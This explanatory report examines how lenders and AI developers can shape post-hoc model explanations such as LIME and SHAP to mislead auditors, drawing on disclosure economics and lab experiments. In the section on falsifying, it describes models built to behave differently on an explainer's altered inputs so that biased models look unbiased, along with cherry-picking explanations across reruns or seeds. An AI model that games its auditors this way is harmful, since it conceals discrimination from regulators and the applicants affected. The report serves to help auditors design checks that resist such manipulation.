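# Developer-supplied model explanations as strategic disclosure: which audits keep them honest

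## What is a developer-supplied explanation, and why might it flatter?

A developer-supplied explanation is a company's account of how an AI model it built or uses reaches its outputs. Banks, insurers and AI companies give these explanations to regulators, customers and outside evaluators, who may have no other way to see how the model works. An explanation may flatter the model because the company benefits when the model looks good and knows more about it than the reader does.

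A regulator might ask a lender that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model to show that the model does not discriminate by race. The lender replies with a report that ranks the facts about an applicant by how much they affect the score, with income at the top and race not listed. The report may be accurate, but it may also be the one that a lender with a discriminatory model would most like to send.

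Regulators have already pursued lenders over this kind of harm. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement also requires Earnest to report regularly on its compliance, so the state will learn about the lender's conduct partly from the lender itself (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025).

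In the running case, the lender is the *developer*, a term used here for both firms that build models and firms that deploy them. The *auditor* is the regulator or an examiner acting for it. The model is a *black box* that turns an applicant's details into a score, but nobody can read the reasons for that score off the model's many learned parameters. An *explanation* is a description of the model, or of one of its decisions, that is simpler than the model itself. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. Any stand-in leaves something out, and the lender decides what its explanation omits.

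Most of the explanations discussed here are *post-hoc*, meaning that the developer computes them after building the model and without simplifying it. They are routine in finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, says that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of respondents using AI used some explainability method, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the research on manipulation.

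### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one decision at a time and needs no access to the model's insides. For a refused loan applicant, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Make a large number of altered copies of the applicant's file, with a higher income in one, a different postcode in another.
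2. Run every copy through the lender's model and record the scores.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real file, so that near-copies count most.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded scores.
5. Report the weights in that formula as the explanation.

Let f be the lender's model, g the simple formula and π(z) the closeness weight on copy z. The analyst chooses the g that minimises Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated formulas. The closeness weight is typically exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real file and σ sets how quickly the weight fades. Someone has to choose σ, the number of copies and how to alter them.

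Ribeiro and colleagues promise only that the formula will be *locally faithful*, meaning that it should match the model's behaviour for applicants similar to this one. They concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even among those applicants, there may be no straight-line formula that fits. They suggest that the analyst estimate how well the formula fits and present that estimate with the explanation.

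SHAP instead divides one prediction among the features that went into it. Lundberg and Lee took the method from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds.

Suppose the lender's score is an estimated probability of default and the model uses only income and postcode. The average score over all applicants is 0.2. One refused applicant scores 0.8, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 0.6. If the analyst fixes only this applicant's income and averages over postcodes, the score is 0.5. If the analyst fixes only the postcode and averages over incomes, it is 0.3. The credit assigned to each feature depends on which one the analyst fixes first, so SHAP averages the credit over both orders.

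| Order of revealing | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Postcode first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income receives 0.4 and postcode 0.2, which sum to the 0.6. For a model with M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the average prediction when the analyst knows only the features in S. With two features, each bracketed weight is ½. With twenty there are over a million sets to consider, so analysts estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, does this with a weighted regression on altered inputs, which makes it a close relative of LIME.

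Lundberg and Lee also proved that this is the only additive division in which the shares sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. But the division is unique only for a given v(S), and "average over postcodes" doesn't specify whose postcodes to average over.

The example also shows that SHAP values don't always show how a model combines its inputs. Revealed separately, income adds 0.3 and postcode adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6. SHAP splits the extra 0.2 evenly, giving income 0.4 and postcode 0.2. A second model in which income always adds 0.4 and postcode always adds 0.2 has the same SHAP values. Only the first lender's model penalises this applicant's low income more heavily because of where the applicant lives, but both lenders file identical explanations.

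### Faithful and flattering explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the deployed model behaves on the cases it decides, and *flattering* if it makes the model look more compliant than it is. The nearest established term for flattering explanations is "fairwashing", which *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Unfaithful explanations do not always flatter, since a carelessly fitted LIME explanation can make a compliant model look non-compliant. A developer can also compute an explanation correctly, report it truthfully and still leave the auditor with the wrong impression.

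Suppose the lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, is then 20 percentage points. The lender computes SHAP values for every applicant without error, but race gets no credit because it is not a feature in the model. The auditor cannot recover the gap from those values and would need the lender's decisions, sorted by race.

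Leaving race out of the inputs is an old idea called "fairness through unawareness". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that it can fail because the remaining features may carry the same information. Such features are called *proxies*, and the usual example in lending is postcode.

Including race among a model's inputs does not solve the problem. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on US census records, including race, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. But the ratio of favourable prediction rates across racial groups was 0.564, well below the 0.8 that American employment law treats as a warning sign. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suspect that other inputs acted as proxies for race. The ratio does not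 by itself establish unlawful discrimination, because a gap in predicted income can also reflect a gap in actual income. The network was also their own test model, not one a firm had deployed. Still, an auditor who relied on the 0.010 alone would not have investigated the disparity or its causes.

A developer can also lower the attribution to a sensitive feature on purpose. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a model with a penalty on the influence of sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but those to marital status and relationship rose because the model had switched to using them as proxies. Their Shapley values divided the demographic parity gap instead of a single prediction, so the sum of these values measured fairness in a way that the attribution to sex alone did not. The researchers could shift credit between features,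 but could not shrink the sum without making the model satisfy demographic parity.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue more generally that an explanation is a statistic. It compresses a complicated function into a few numbers, much as a mean compresses a dataset, and can be used to answer only certain questions. Zero attribution to a protected feature, for example, does not show that a model is fair. Where a measure of a property already exists, as it does for several notions of fairness, they advise using it directly instead of inferring the property from a general-purpose explanation. That seems right for the lender's case, and it limits how much even a perfectly honest SHAP report could help the regulator.

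An auditor may not be able to rely on SHAP to find the proxies. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful to the individual model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, either feature can come out as the main driver, each roughly half the time. The ranking changes because the models themselves differ, not because SHAP makes an error, though the models may predict about equally well. They found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they conclude that searching for proxy discrimination by SHAP ranking is unreliable when features are correlated.

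### Cooperative and adversarial settings

LIME and SHAP can still be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that sorted posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centers on the difference between cooperative settings and adversarial ones like the lender's. In a cooperative setting, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. The standard example is debugging, and another is a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, their interests are opposed. When a bank refuses a loan and the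 applicant wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory, the bank must supply the explanation that the applicant, or an examiner acting for the applicant, would use against it. The bank therefore has an incentive to give reasons that nobody can contest, and none to give real insight.

The bank can do this because, as Bordt and colleagues argue in that 2022 paper, a complicated black box generally contains no single "true internal reason" for a decision. Different methods highlight different aspects of the same function, and there is no mathematical basis for calling one of them correct. In a cooperative setting this variety is useful, because someone debugging the model can look at all of the explanations.

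Their division is a little too simple for regulation. A lender whose model is fair wants the auditor to find that out, so its interests largely match the auditor's. Bordt and colleagues also note that a provider who expects to be around for a long time has a reason to be truthful that a one-time provider lacks. But the auditor cannot tell at the outset which sort of lender has sent the report.

### The lender and the auditor as players

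Economists study this situation as a game between a *sender*, who knows something and chooses a message, and a *receiver*, who reads the message and acts. Here the lender is the sender and the auditor is the receiver. The sender's *type* is what it privately knows, in this case whether the lender's model discriminates. The auditor's belief about the type is called the *prior* before it reads the message and the *posterior* afterward.

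Suppose an auditor believes that 70 of 100 lenders have compliant models. All 70 can produce a clean SHAP report. If half of the 30 discriminatory lenders can also produce one, the auditor will see 85 clean reports, and the probability that a lender with a clean report is compliant will be 70/85, or about 82%. If none of the 30 could produce one, a clean report would prove compliance. If all 30 could, the probability would stay at the prior of 70%, and the auditor would have learned nothing from the reports, even though all 100 looked accurate.

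An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which no player would do better by changing course alone, and in which the receiver's beliefs fit what the senders do. It is not an equilibrium for discriminatory lenders to confess while the auditor approves every clean report, because any one of those lenders would gain by sending a clean report instead. Suppose that clean reports take no effort or money to produce, that the auditor distrusts a lender who sends anything else, and that the auditor approves any lender who seems at least 60% likely to be compliant. Then all 100 lenders, 70 of them compliant, can send clean reports and win approval, and nobody gains by deviating. If the auditor's threshold is 80% instead, the same reports fail for everyone, including the 70 compliant lenders. Those 70 therefore have their own reason to want a kind of report that a discriminatory lender could not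 send.

In textbook models of disclosure, the sender knows its own type, but a real lender that has never calculated its approval rates by race doesn't know its type and may prefer not to find out.

### Withholding, selecting and falsifying

A developer with something to hide can *withhold* information without disclosing anything false. For example, a lender might send its SHAP report but not its approval rates by race, or it might send nothing at all.

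The lender can *select* an explanation by computing several, each by a defensible method, and submitting the one that reads best. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe a simple version in which the provider reruns a method that involves randomness until it yields an explanation the provider likes. The result is still technically correct. Caraker and colleagues' finding suggests another version, in which the lender retrains the model under twenty seeds and deploys the model whose explanation ranks income first. Selecting usually involves some withholding, since the lender does not mention the explanations it discarded, but an auditor who checks the submitted report will find that its numbers are right.

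The lender can also *falsify* an explanation by sending one that does not describe the deployed model's behaviour. The crude way is to make the numbers up. The lender could also run SHAP on a cleaner model than the one it uses for real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP cannot detect this switch, because they work only from the outputs of whatever model the analyst queries. A subtler way is to build a model that behaves differently on the altered copies than on real files. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, with racially biased models whose explanations made them look unbiased. Even when the analyst runs LIME honestly on such a model after it is deployed, the explanation is false because it describes how the model treats the altered copies, not real applicants.

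## Would developers with good models reveal the truth unprompted?

Suppose the 70 compliant lenders in the earlier example have the report they wanted, one that a discriminatory lender could not send. An independent laboratory scores each lender's model from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and gives the lender a certificate that nobody can forge. The lender can show the certificate to the auditor or withhold it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that almost all firms in this position would disclose even if no law required it, a result economists call *unraveling*.

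### How silence unravels

Suppose each score is equally common, and the auditor rates a silent lender at the average score of all silent lenders. A lender wants the highest rating it can get, so it shows its certificate whenever its score is above that average.

| Scores still silent | Auditor's rating for silence | Scores that now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
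| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A lender with a 3 gains nothing by disclosing at first, because silence also earns it a 3. Silence hurts it only after the lenders with 4s and 5s have disclosed. At the end only the lenders with 1s are silent, and the auditor correctly reads silence as a 1. The lenders and the auditor can reason through the whole table before anyone sends anything, so this doesn't have to happen in stages.

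Other equilibria exist in theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, describe one in which nobody discloses because the receiver would respond to any disclosure with the lowest possible rating. They dismiss it because a receiver who sees a genuine 5 would have no reason to rate it a 1.

The result is attractive to regulators because they could get the truth out of developers without a disclosure mandate, just by making sure that certificates are trustworthy and cheap. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, list some facts that are hard to reconcile with this result. Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in the late 1990s, after which sales became more sensitive to hygiene and hospitalisations for food-borne illness fell. If diners had already been inferring poor hygiene from a missing grade, they would have learned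 nothing new from the cards. The National Restaurant Association also fought the requirement, and car dealers and hospitals fought similar ones. Their lobbying would have been a waste of money if customers already treated silence as a sign of poor quality.

So at least one of the assumptions fails in practice. The argument needs five:

1. A developer cannot send a false message without the auditor noticing.
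2. Disclosure is free.
3. The auditor knows that the developer has the information.
4. The developer always wants a higher rating.
5. The auditor is sceptical of silence, and rates it no higher than the developers who choose it deserve.

We can measure the damage from each failure by replacing the five scores with a quality q, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The auditor's rating is its best estimate of q, and the developer's payoff is that rating minus any cost of disclosing. When all five conditions hold, every developer with q above 0 discloses.

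### When disclosure costs something

To disclose, a developer might have to pay an outside validator or reveal information useful to competitors. A frontier AI company could cite competition as its reason for redacting a report to an outside evaluator. Robert Verrecchia (1983) developed the standard model of such disclosure costs.

Let the cost be 0.1, and let t be the quality at which a developer doesn't care whether it discloses. Everyone below t stays silent, so silent developers have an average quality of t/2, and that is their rating. A developer at t that discloses gets t − 0.1. The two payoffs are equal at t, so

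t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2.

The bottom 20% of developers stay silent, and the auditor rates them all at 0.1. For any cost c, the threshold is 2c, so all developers stay silent once the cost reaches 0.5.

A small cost therefore does limited harm. The auditor still knows every silent developer is in the bottom fifth, so it could examine only those developers. But the auditor cannot tell a developer at 0.01 from one at 0.19, and a regulator may care most about differences at that end of the scale.

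### When the developer may have nothing to show

A lender that sends no approval rates by race may be hiding them, or it may never have calculated them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) traces theories of why firms conceal bad news to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, whose model depends on this ambiguity.

Suppose that disclosure is free again, but a developer has evidence of its quality only with probability p. A developer without evidence has to stay silent and cannot prove that it has nothing. A developer with evidence stays silent if its quality is below some threshold t. Two groups are then silent:

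- developers without evidence, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and have an average quality of ½;
- developers hiding evidence, who make up a share p·t and have an average quality of t/2.

The auditor rates silence at the average over both groups. A developer at the threshold is indifferent, so that average must equal t:

t = [ (1 − p)·½ + p·t·(t/2) ] / [ (1 − p) + p·t ].

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

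t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

The threshold is 0.414 when p = 0.5 and 0.240 when p = 0.9. Even at p = 0.99, developers below 0.091 can stay silent and be mistaken for the few that really have nothing to show.

In this model, the auditor rates silent developers correctly on average but can be wrong about individual ones. At p = 0.9, about 68% of the silent developers are hiding something. The other 32% are not, and their average quality is 0.5, yet they unfairly get the same rating of 0.240.

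These developers should gather the evidence if they can run the test in private, because they can then show a good result and withhold a bad one. But if the law makes developers disclose whatever they know, they may prefer not to test. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite that sellers under such a rule may choose not to collect data on quality, so that nobody can later demand it from them. A lender that fears liability for a known racial gap has an obvious reason not to calculate it. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the calculation as well as the disclosure of its result, which pushes p towards 1 and the threshold towards 0.

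### When a higher rating is not always better

Regulators often approve or refuse a model rather than rate its developer on a scale, so a developer that is going to pass anyway gains nothing from a better rating.

In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 5, suppose the pass mark is 3. If every lender stays silent, the auditor estimates each score at 3 and passes them all, including the 1s. A lender with a 5 could show its certificate, but it would pass anyway. If the auditor instead announces that it will fail any lender that stays silent, the 3s, 4s and 5s disclose. The remaining lenders average 1.5, so the auditor is right to fail them. Both patterns are equilibria. Which one occurs may depend on what the auditor has said about silence beforehand, and making that announcement takes very little effort.

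Competition can also lead a high-quality firm to prefer not to disclose its quality. In Hotz and Xiao's model, disclosure is free and two firms sell products that differ in quality and in a feature on which tastes vary. Under some patterns of taste, buyers who learn that a product is good see the two products as closer substitutes, so both firms have to cut prices and earn less. This applies more to published explanations than to those a lender gives an examiner in confidence, which rivals and customers never see.

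A developer may also not know what its reader wants. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng consider senders who dislike risk and are unsure of the audience's preferences. A lender, for example, might not know whether its examiner cares more about cautious lending or wide access to credit. If its approval rate is extremely high or low, disclosing it is risky, because one kind of examiner will be delighted and the other appalled. Bond and Zeng show that senders with extreme information stay silent and those in the middle disclose, so silence doesn't necessarily mean the news is bad. They cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

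### Are receivers sceptical enough?

The last condition concerns the auditor's psychology, and Jin and colleagues tested it in the laboratory. They removed the other obstacles by making disclosure free, ensuring that senders always had the information and that everyone knew this, and using software that made lying impossible.

In the experiment, 212 students at New York University each played 45 rounds. In every round the computer paired them anonymously, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and drew a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender saw the number and chose whether to report it or skip. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Nobody found out afterwards whether a guess was right. The students played 4,770 games in total, or 9,540 rounds counting each student's separately.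 The main analysis leaves out the first five rounds because students were still learning the game.

Unraveling was about half complete. Senders disclosed nearly all of the 4s and 5s and 88.6% of the 3s, but only 40.8% of the 2s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers guessed 2.02 on average, while the undisclosed numbers averaged 1.58. Both averages would have been 1 if unraveling had been complete.

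Given those guesses, the senders behaved sensibly. Receivers guessed about 2 when a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 had no reason to report it. The chain of disclosure stopped because the receivers' guesses about silent senders were too generous.

These figures come from the 2015 working paper. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) published a revised version under almost the same title, based mainly on 324 other subjects. In its online appendix, Jin and colleagues explain that they kept the New York sessions only as a robustness check, because they had not asked those subjects about their beliefs. The appendix also counts all 45 rounds, which shifts the numbers a little. It compares the New York sessions with the Harvard Business School sessions that used the same rules:

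| | New York University | Harvard Business School |
|---|---|---|
| 1s disclosed | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| 2s disclosed | 39.8% | 42.6% |
| 3s disclosed | 86.0% | 77.9% |
| 4s disclosed | 97.7% | 92.6% |
| 5s disclosed | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Average undisclosed number | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The Harvard subjects disclosed fewer of their high numbers, but the finding still holds in the revision because receivers overestimated silent senders by about the same amount in both places, 0.45 and 0.48.

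Misjudging how senders behave cannot be the whole reason receivers guessed too high. In an extra task, Jin and colleagues asked 38 of the New York subjects to guess numbers that they had withheld as senders in earlier rounds. They still guessed 0.34 too high on average. These subjects presumably knew their own habits but failed to infer from them how low the withheld numbers were. Telling receivers that they were playing a computer programmed to maximise its earnings lowered their guesses by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. An auditor who knows that a lender is out for profit could make the same mistake.

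Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's theory of *cursed equilibrium* gives a way to measure the mistake. A cursed receiver's estimate is a weighted average of the correct inference from silence and the estimate it would make if silence carried no information. In the New York sessions these estimates are 1.58 and 3, so a guess of 2.02 implies a weight w of about 0.31 on the second. In the model with quality between 0 and 1, an auditor with that weight rates silence at (1 − w)·t/2 + w·½. Setting this equal to t gives t = w/(1 + w), or about 0.24. By this rough calculation, the credulity found in the laboratory would keep about as many developers silent as a disclosure cost of 0.12.

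Telling both players the true number after every round was the only kind of feedback that came close to restoring full disclosure. Jin and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 34 subjects. Over the last ten rounds, senders disclosed every 3, 4 and 5 and 85.2% of the 2s, and receivers' average guess when senders stayed silent fell to 1.23. Jin and colleagues kept this qualification in their 2021 article, writing that many receivers are too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback".

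Feedback that was easier to provide had less effect. Telling subjects the average of the numbers that senders had disclosed left guesses slightly worse than before. Telling them how often senders had disclosed and withheld each number worked better. Among 34 subjects, it raised disclosure of 2s from 45.5% to 73.9%, though the rate did not rise significantly further over the five extra rounds. In a version of the game with ten secret numbers, the same information again brought receivers' guesses closer to the best response.

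Without feedback, the students' guesses after silence hardly changed over 40 rounds. Bank examiners may be more suspicious by training, but they also lack feedback if nobody ever finds out what the silent lenders' models were like. A regulator would provide the kind of feedback that worked if it fully examined a few silent lenders each year and told its staff what it found.

### When there is more evidence than the auditor will read

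In the certificate example, a lender has one fact to show or hide. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that senders in many settings have verifiable information about several attributes. A lender could report its model's accuracy, its stability over time, or its approval gap by race or by sex, and it could report any of these for a single region or year. It can therefore withhold unfavorable results while still disclosing others.

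Farina and colleagues tested this with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, and which N balls the computer had drawn from it. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show the receiver up to K of the drawn balls but could not alter them. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher that number was.

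When senders had only one ball, they showed it 66% of the time. When they could choose one ball from 10 or from 50, they showed one essentially every time, because they nearly always had a good one to show.

How strongly an A ball suggests a red urn depends on how many balls the sender chose from. If the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the chance that the urn is red rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender had 50 balls and always shows the best one, an A raises the chance only from 50% to 50.1%, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time.

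Receivers guessed 82% in the first case, which is exactly right. In the second they lowered their guess to 64%, which was not nearly enough. Part of the gap is excusable, since a minority of senders with a yellow urn chose not to show their best balls, which made an A somewhat more informative than it would otherwise have been. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse, and found receivers too optimistic even after allowing for them. Deception-averse senders earned less than those who showed their best evidence, and there are probably few of them among firms with a licence at stake.

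This weakens the case for a plain disclosure mandate. Requiring every developer to submit an explanation only prevents silence, and a developer with fifty explanations to choose from would have submitted one anyway. Asking for more explanations helps only if the developer has few to choose from. Farina and colleagues measured how much an ideal reader could learn from what senders chose to show, using the correlation between the reader's guess and the truth. When senders had 10 balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.82. With 50 balls, it rose from 0.38 to 0.39. An auditor who reads three reports therefore needs some idea of how many the developer could have sent.

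### When a bad model can produce the same explanation

In every case so far, the developer's message is true, and a developer with a worse model could not have sent it. The auditor may not learn everything, but it can be sure that a certificate marked 5 does not belong to a model of quality 1. Economists call such a message *verifiable*. Most explanations of AI models are not verifiable in this sense, and for this report that matters more than all the other failures combined.

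Suppose there are no certificates. A lender with a score of 5 tries to stand out by sending a clean SHAP report, one in which neither race nor any obvious proxy gets much weight. If the lenders with 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s can all produce the same report, the auditor should rate it at 3, the same as a silent lender, and the 5s gain nothing. Since the 5s never separate themselves, the rating for silence never drops to 2, and the lenders below them never come under pressure to disclose. The chain of disclosure therefore never starts, whereas in the laboratory it started but stopped partway.

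A lender with a bad model can produce a clean report without falsifying anything, for example when race is not among the model's inputs. The lender can also produce a false report that the auditor cannot detect, as with the biased models that Slack and colleagues built. Checking the arithmetic would not expose the lender in either case.

Verifiability comes in degrees, though, and partial protection is worth having. Suppose that a lender with a 5 can always produce a clean report and that each worse lender can do so with probability r. Those who can send one do, and the rest stay silent. The average score behind a clean report is then

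(5 + 10r) / (1 + 4r).

If nobody can imitate the report (r = 0), it is worth 5. It is worth about 4.3 if one worse lender in ten can imitate it, 3.3 if one in two can, and 3 if all of them can (r = 1). The first few imitators do the most damage to the honest lender, since going from none to one in ten lowers the report's value by about 0.7, while going from one in two to all of them lowers it by only about 0.3. An audit that lets a few bad models through is still much better than none, but lenders with 5s have a strong interest in closing the remaining gap.

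At r = 1 the explanation becomes what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information, but only as far as the interests of sender and receiver overlap.

In their best-known example, quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b. If b is 0.1, a mild conflict, the developer can convey at most whether its quality is above or below 0.3. The auditor estimates 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Any finer scale would fail because developers just below each boundary would claim to be above it. When b is 0.25 or more, the developer's messages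 convey nothing about quality.

A lender usually wants the highest rating a regulator will give, whatever the true quality of its model. If the regulator can't verify what lenders report, every lender sends whichever message earns the best rating, and the regulator has to ignore it. If the messages are verifiable, the same incentive leads lenders with good models to disclose. Opposed interests therefore undermine honest disclosure when developers can fake the evidence, but not otherwise. Unverifiable explanations work well enough in cooperative settings such as debugging because the developer and the person receiving the explanation want the same outcome.

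Farina and colleagues note that senders in cheap-talk experiments typically reveal more than this theory predicts for people who care only about money, which other researchers attribute to a dislike of lying. They also note that receivers are typically too trusting, so a regulator who relied on developers to be honest would risk believing misleading explanations.

Farina and colleagues argue that penalties for lying require some way of finding out who lied, which itself takes resources. This is their answer to the usual reply that lying to a regulator is illegal and the threat of a fine makes a message verifiable enough. For explanations, a law against false statements also does not cover a lender whose clean SHAP report is accurate, because that lender has not lied.

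By contrast, an auditor with the decision records and the applicants' race can recompute the lender's demographic parity gap. A lender whose gap is 20 percentage points cannot calculate a gap of 2 points from those records without altering them. A lender with a small gap can therefore gain by reporting it, and once enough such lenders do, the auditor has grounds to ask why the others sent only a SHAP chart.

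## What does a developer gain by choosing the explanation method?

A developer that cannot fake or hide a result may still be free to choose the test that produces it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much this freedom is worth. In their model, the sender openly chooses a test before anyone knows the outcome. The receiver then learns the outcome, whatever it is, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In their example, a prosecutor decides how to investigate a defendant who the judge thinks is 30% likely to be guilty. The same numbers can describe an audit.

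### How 30 compliant models win 60 approvals

Suppose only 30 of 100 lenders have compliant models, instead of the 70 assumed earlier. The auditor approves any model that is at least 50% likely to comply, which is the right rule if wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are equally bad. Without reports, it refuses all 100 models. If the lenders use a perfect explanation method, it approves the 30 compliant ones.

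The lenders as a group can do better with a method that misses some violations. Say that it clears every compliant model and a share q of the others. After a clean report, the auditor's belief that the model complies is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7 the reports come out like this:

| | Clean report | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
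| Compliant | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Non-compliant | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 clean reports come from compliant models, which is just enough for the auditor to approve all 60, even though it knows that only 30 of the 100 models comply. Nobody has deceived the auditor, because it knows how the method works and why the lenders chose it. It could not do better by refusing to approve the 60 models.

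The reports don't improve the auditor's decisions, though. With them, it decides correctly on 70 models (the 30 compliant ones it approves and the 40 it refuses), and it would also have been right about 70 if it had refused every model. The method may still look good in marketing because it never flags a compliant model. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is true of the sender's best test in general. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is correct.

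A lender can miss 3/7 of the violations without randomizing. Suppose 40 of the 70 bad models discriminate through postcode, and the other 30 through a combination of features that a ranking of single features does not reveal. An ordinary feature ranking would then clear exactly those 30.

The result also doesn't depend on the auditor approving at exactly 50%. If the method clears 29 bad models instead of 30, the auditor believes a model with a clean report is good with probability 30/59, or 50.8%, and the lenders lose one approval. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff rarely depends on how the receiver breaks ties.

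### The general rule

Let v(μ) be the developer's payoff when the auditor believes that the model complies with probability μ. In the example, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. A test turns the prior μ₀ into one of several posteriors, and τ(μ) is the probability of ending up at μ. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors to average out to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that there is no other restriction, so the developer's best payoff is

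V(μ₀) = max over τ of Σ τ(μ)·v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ)·μ = μ₀.

V is the *concave envelope* of v, the lowest curve that is never below v and never bends upward. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of v. In the audit, V rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and then stays at 1, so V(0.3) = 0.6. The developer gains from choosing the test whenever V is above v at the prior.

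The formula suggests two ways for a regulator to make the choice of method less valuable. One is to remove the jump in the payoff at the pass mark by charging each lender a fee proportional to the probability that its model breaks the rules. Then v would be a straight line, V would equal v, and no method would save lenders money on average. The other is to raise the pass mark. At 0.75, the developer's best payoff falls to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. The lenders' best method then gets only 10 bad models approved, and the auditor decides correctly on 90 of the 100. But the auditor has to stick to the higher mark, and an auditor who counts both errors equally will be tempted to approve a model that is 60% likely to comply given its report.

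### When the model fits

The calculation assumes that the developer fixes the method before seeing results and reports whatever it finds, and that the auditor knows how often the method clears good models and how often it clears bad ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real example is medical research. Drug companies must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance, and the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

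An ordinary SHAP report may meet none of these conditions. The lender can adjust the settings after seeing the chart, the auditor may not know how often such charts miss a violation, and the lender can discard an unfavorable chart.

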